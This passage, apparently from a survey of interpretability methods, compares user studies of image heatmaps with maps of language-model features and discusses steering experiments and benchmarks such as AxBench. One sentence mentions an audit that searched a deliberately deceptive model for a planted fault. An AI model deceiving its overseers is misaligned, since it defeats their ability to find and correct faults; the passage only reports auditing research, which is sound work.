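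Heatmaps, the usual local explanation, have a mixed record too. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), Colin, Fel and colleagues recruited 1,150 people to learn how a classifier behaves and then predict its answers on new images. On the measure that Fel and colleagues later used for CRAFT, the best heatmap method helped people with huskies and wolves and helped slightly with leaves. It scored 1.00 on a set of ImageNet images, which means it gave no benefit there.

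Colin, Fel and colleagues also found that standard measures of faithfulness did not predict which heatmaps would help people. A faithful explanation can be too complicated to use, so testing for faithfulness can't replace testing with users, or vice versa.

None of these experiments tested a complete activation atlas, and an icon for an average vector might help people more or less than an icon for a single unit. But the experiments show that image methods became popular without strong evidence that the methods helped people. Vision researchers did not have to pass a stricter test than language researchers before using their maps.

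User studies of language-model maps are scarce. The students who rated ConceptViz had nothing to compare it with, and COCKATIEL left its user test for future work. The audit that used natural language autoencoders on a deceptive model measured success at finding a fault, but it tested AI agents reading explanations, not people using a map.

A more informative study would give two groups the same passages and feature labels, but give one group a map and the other a search box. Both groups would try to predict the model's responses to new prompts, or to find a fault that the researchers had planted. If the groups did equally well, any benefit would come from the labels, not the map.

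### Counting labels and judging text

Hypotheses about an image classifier are easy to test. To check the one about the shark and the baseball, a program can paste the patch onto 1,000 photographs, run the network on each and count how many labels change. Anyone who repeats the test with the same files should get the same count.

Free text has no such list of outcomes. A model that strongly represents "baseball" might mention a pitcher, a stadium or a famous player, and a program that counts the word "baseball" would miss all three. AxBench therefore needs a language model as a judge. With 500 concepts, 10 instructions and 14 steering strengths, each steering method produces

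500 × 10 × 14 = 70,000

responses per layer. Generating and judging this many responses is feasible, but it takes far more compute than classifying 1,000 photographs, and the judge's mistakes affect the result.

Some text tests are as easy to score as image tests. Friedman and colleagues counted how often a simplified model predicted the same next character as the original. Durrani and colleagues counted how often words from a cluster changed a classifier's answer. These measures work because the task has a short answer. Chatbot responses are harder to compare because two of them can begin with the same word and give opposite advice.

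Jørgensen and Hansen argue that steering provides a causal test for language models that avoids the misleading patterns in any particular dataset. If strengthening a supposed baseball feature makes the model write about baseball in response to unrelated instructions, that is evidence of the feature's effect, which adds to the evidence from the passages that activate it. The best example of this test applied to a map is Lu and colleagues' steering along the Assistant Axis, because it changed how often models gave harmful answers.

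Steering changes the activations directly and may produce a vector that no text would produce, whereas pasting a patch changes the input and leaves the network to compute its own activations. The experimenter must also choose how strongly to steer, and Wu and colleagues found that stronger steering made responses follow the instructions less well with every method they tried. Carter and colleagues compared their patches with random noise, and a steering experiment needs a similar control, such as a random direction of the same length.

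Steering tests a direction, but a region of a UMAP layout is only a group of points. To get a direction from a region, a researcher could average the full-length vectors of its points, subtract the average of all the vectors, and steer with the result. In AxBench, a similar difference between averages steered better than SAE features did, though it still scored only 0.239 out of 2.
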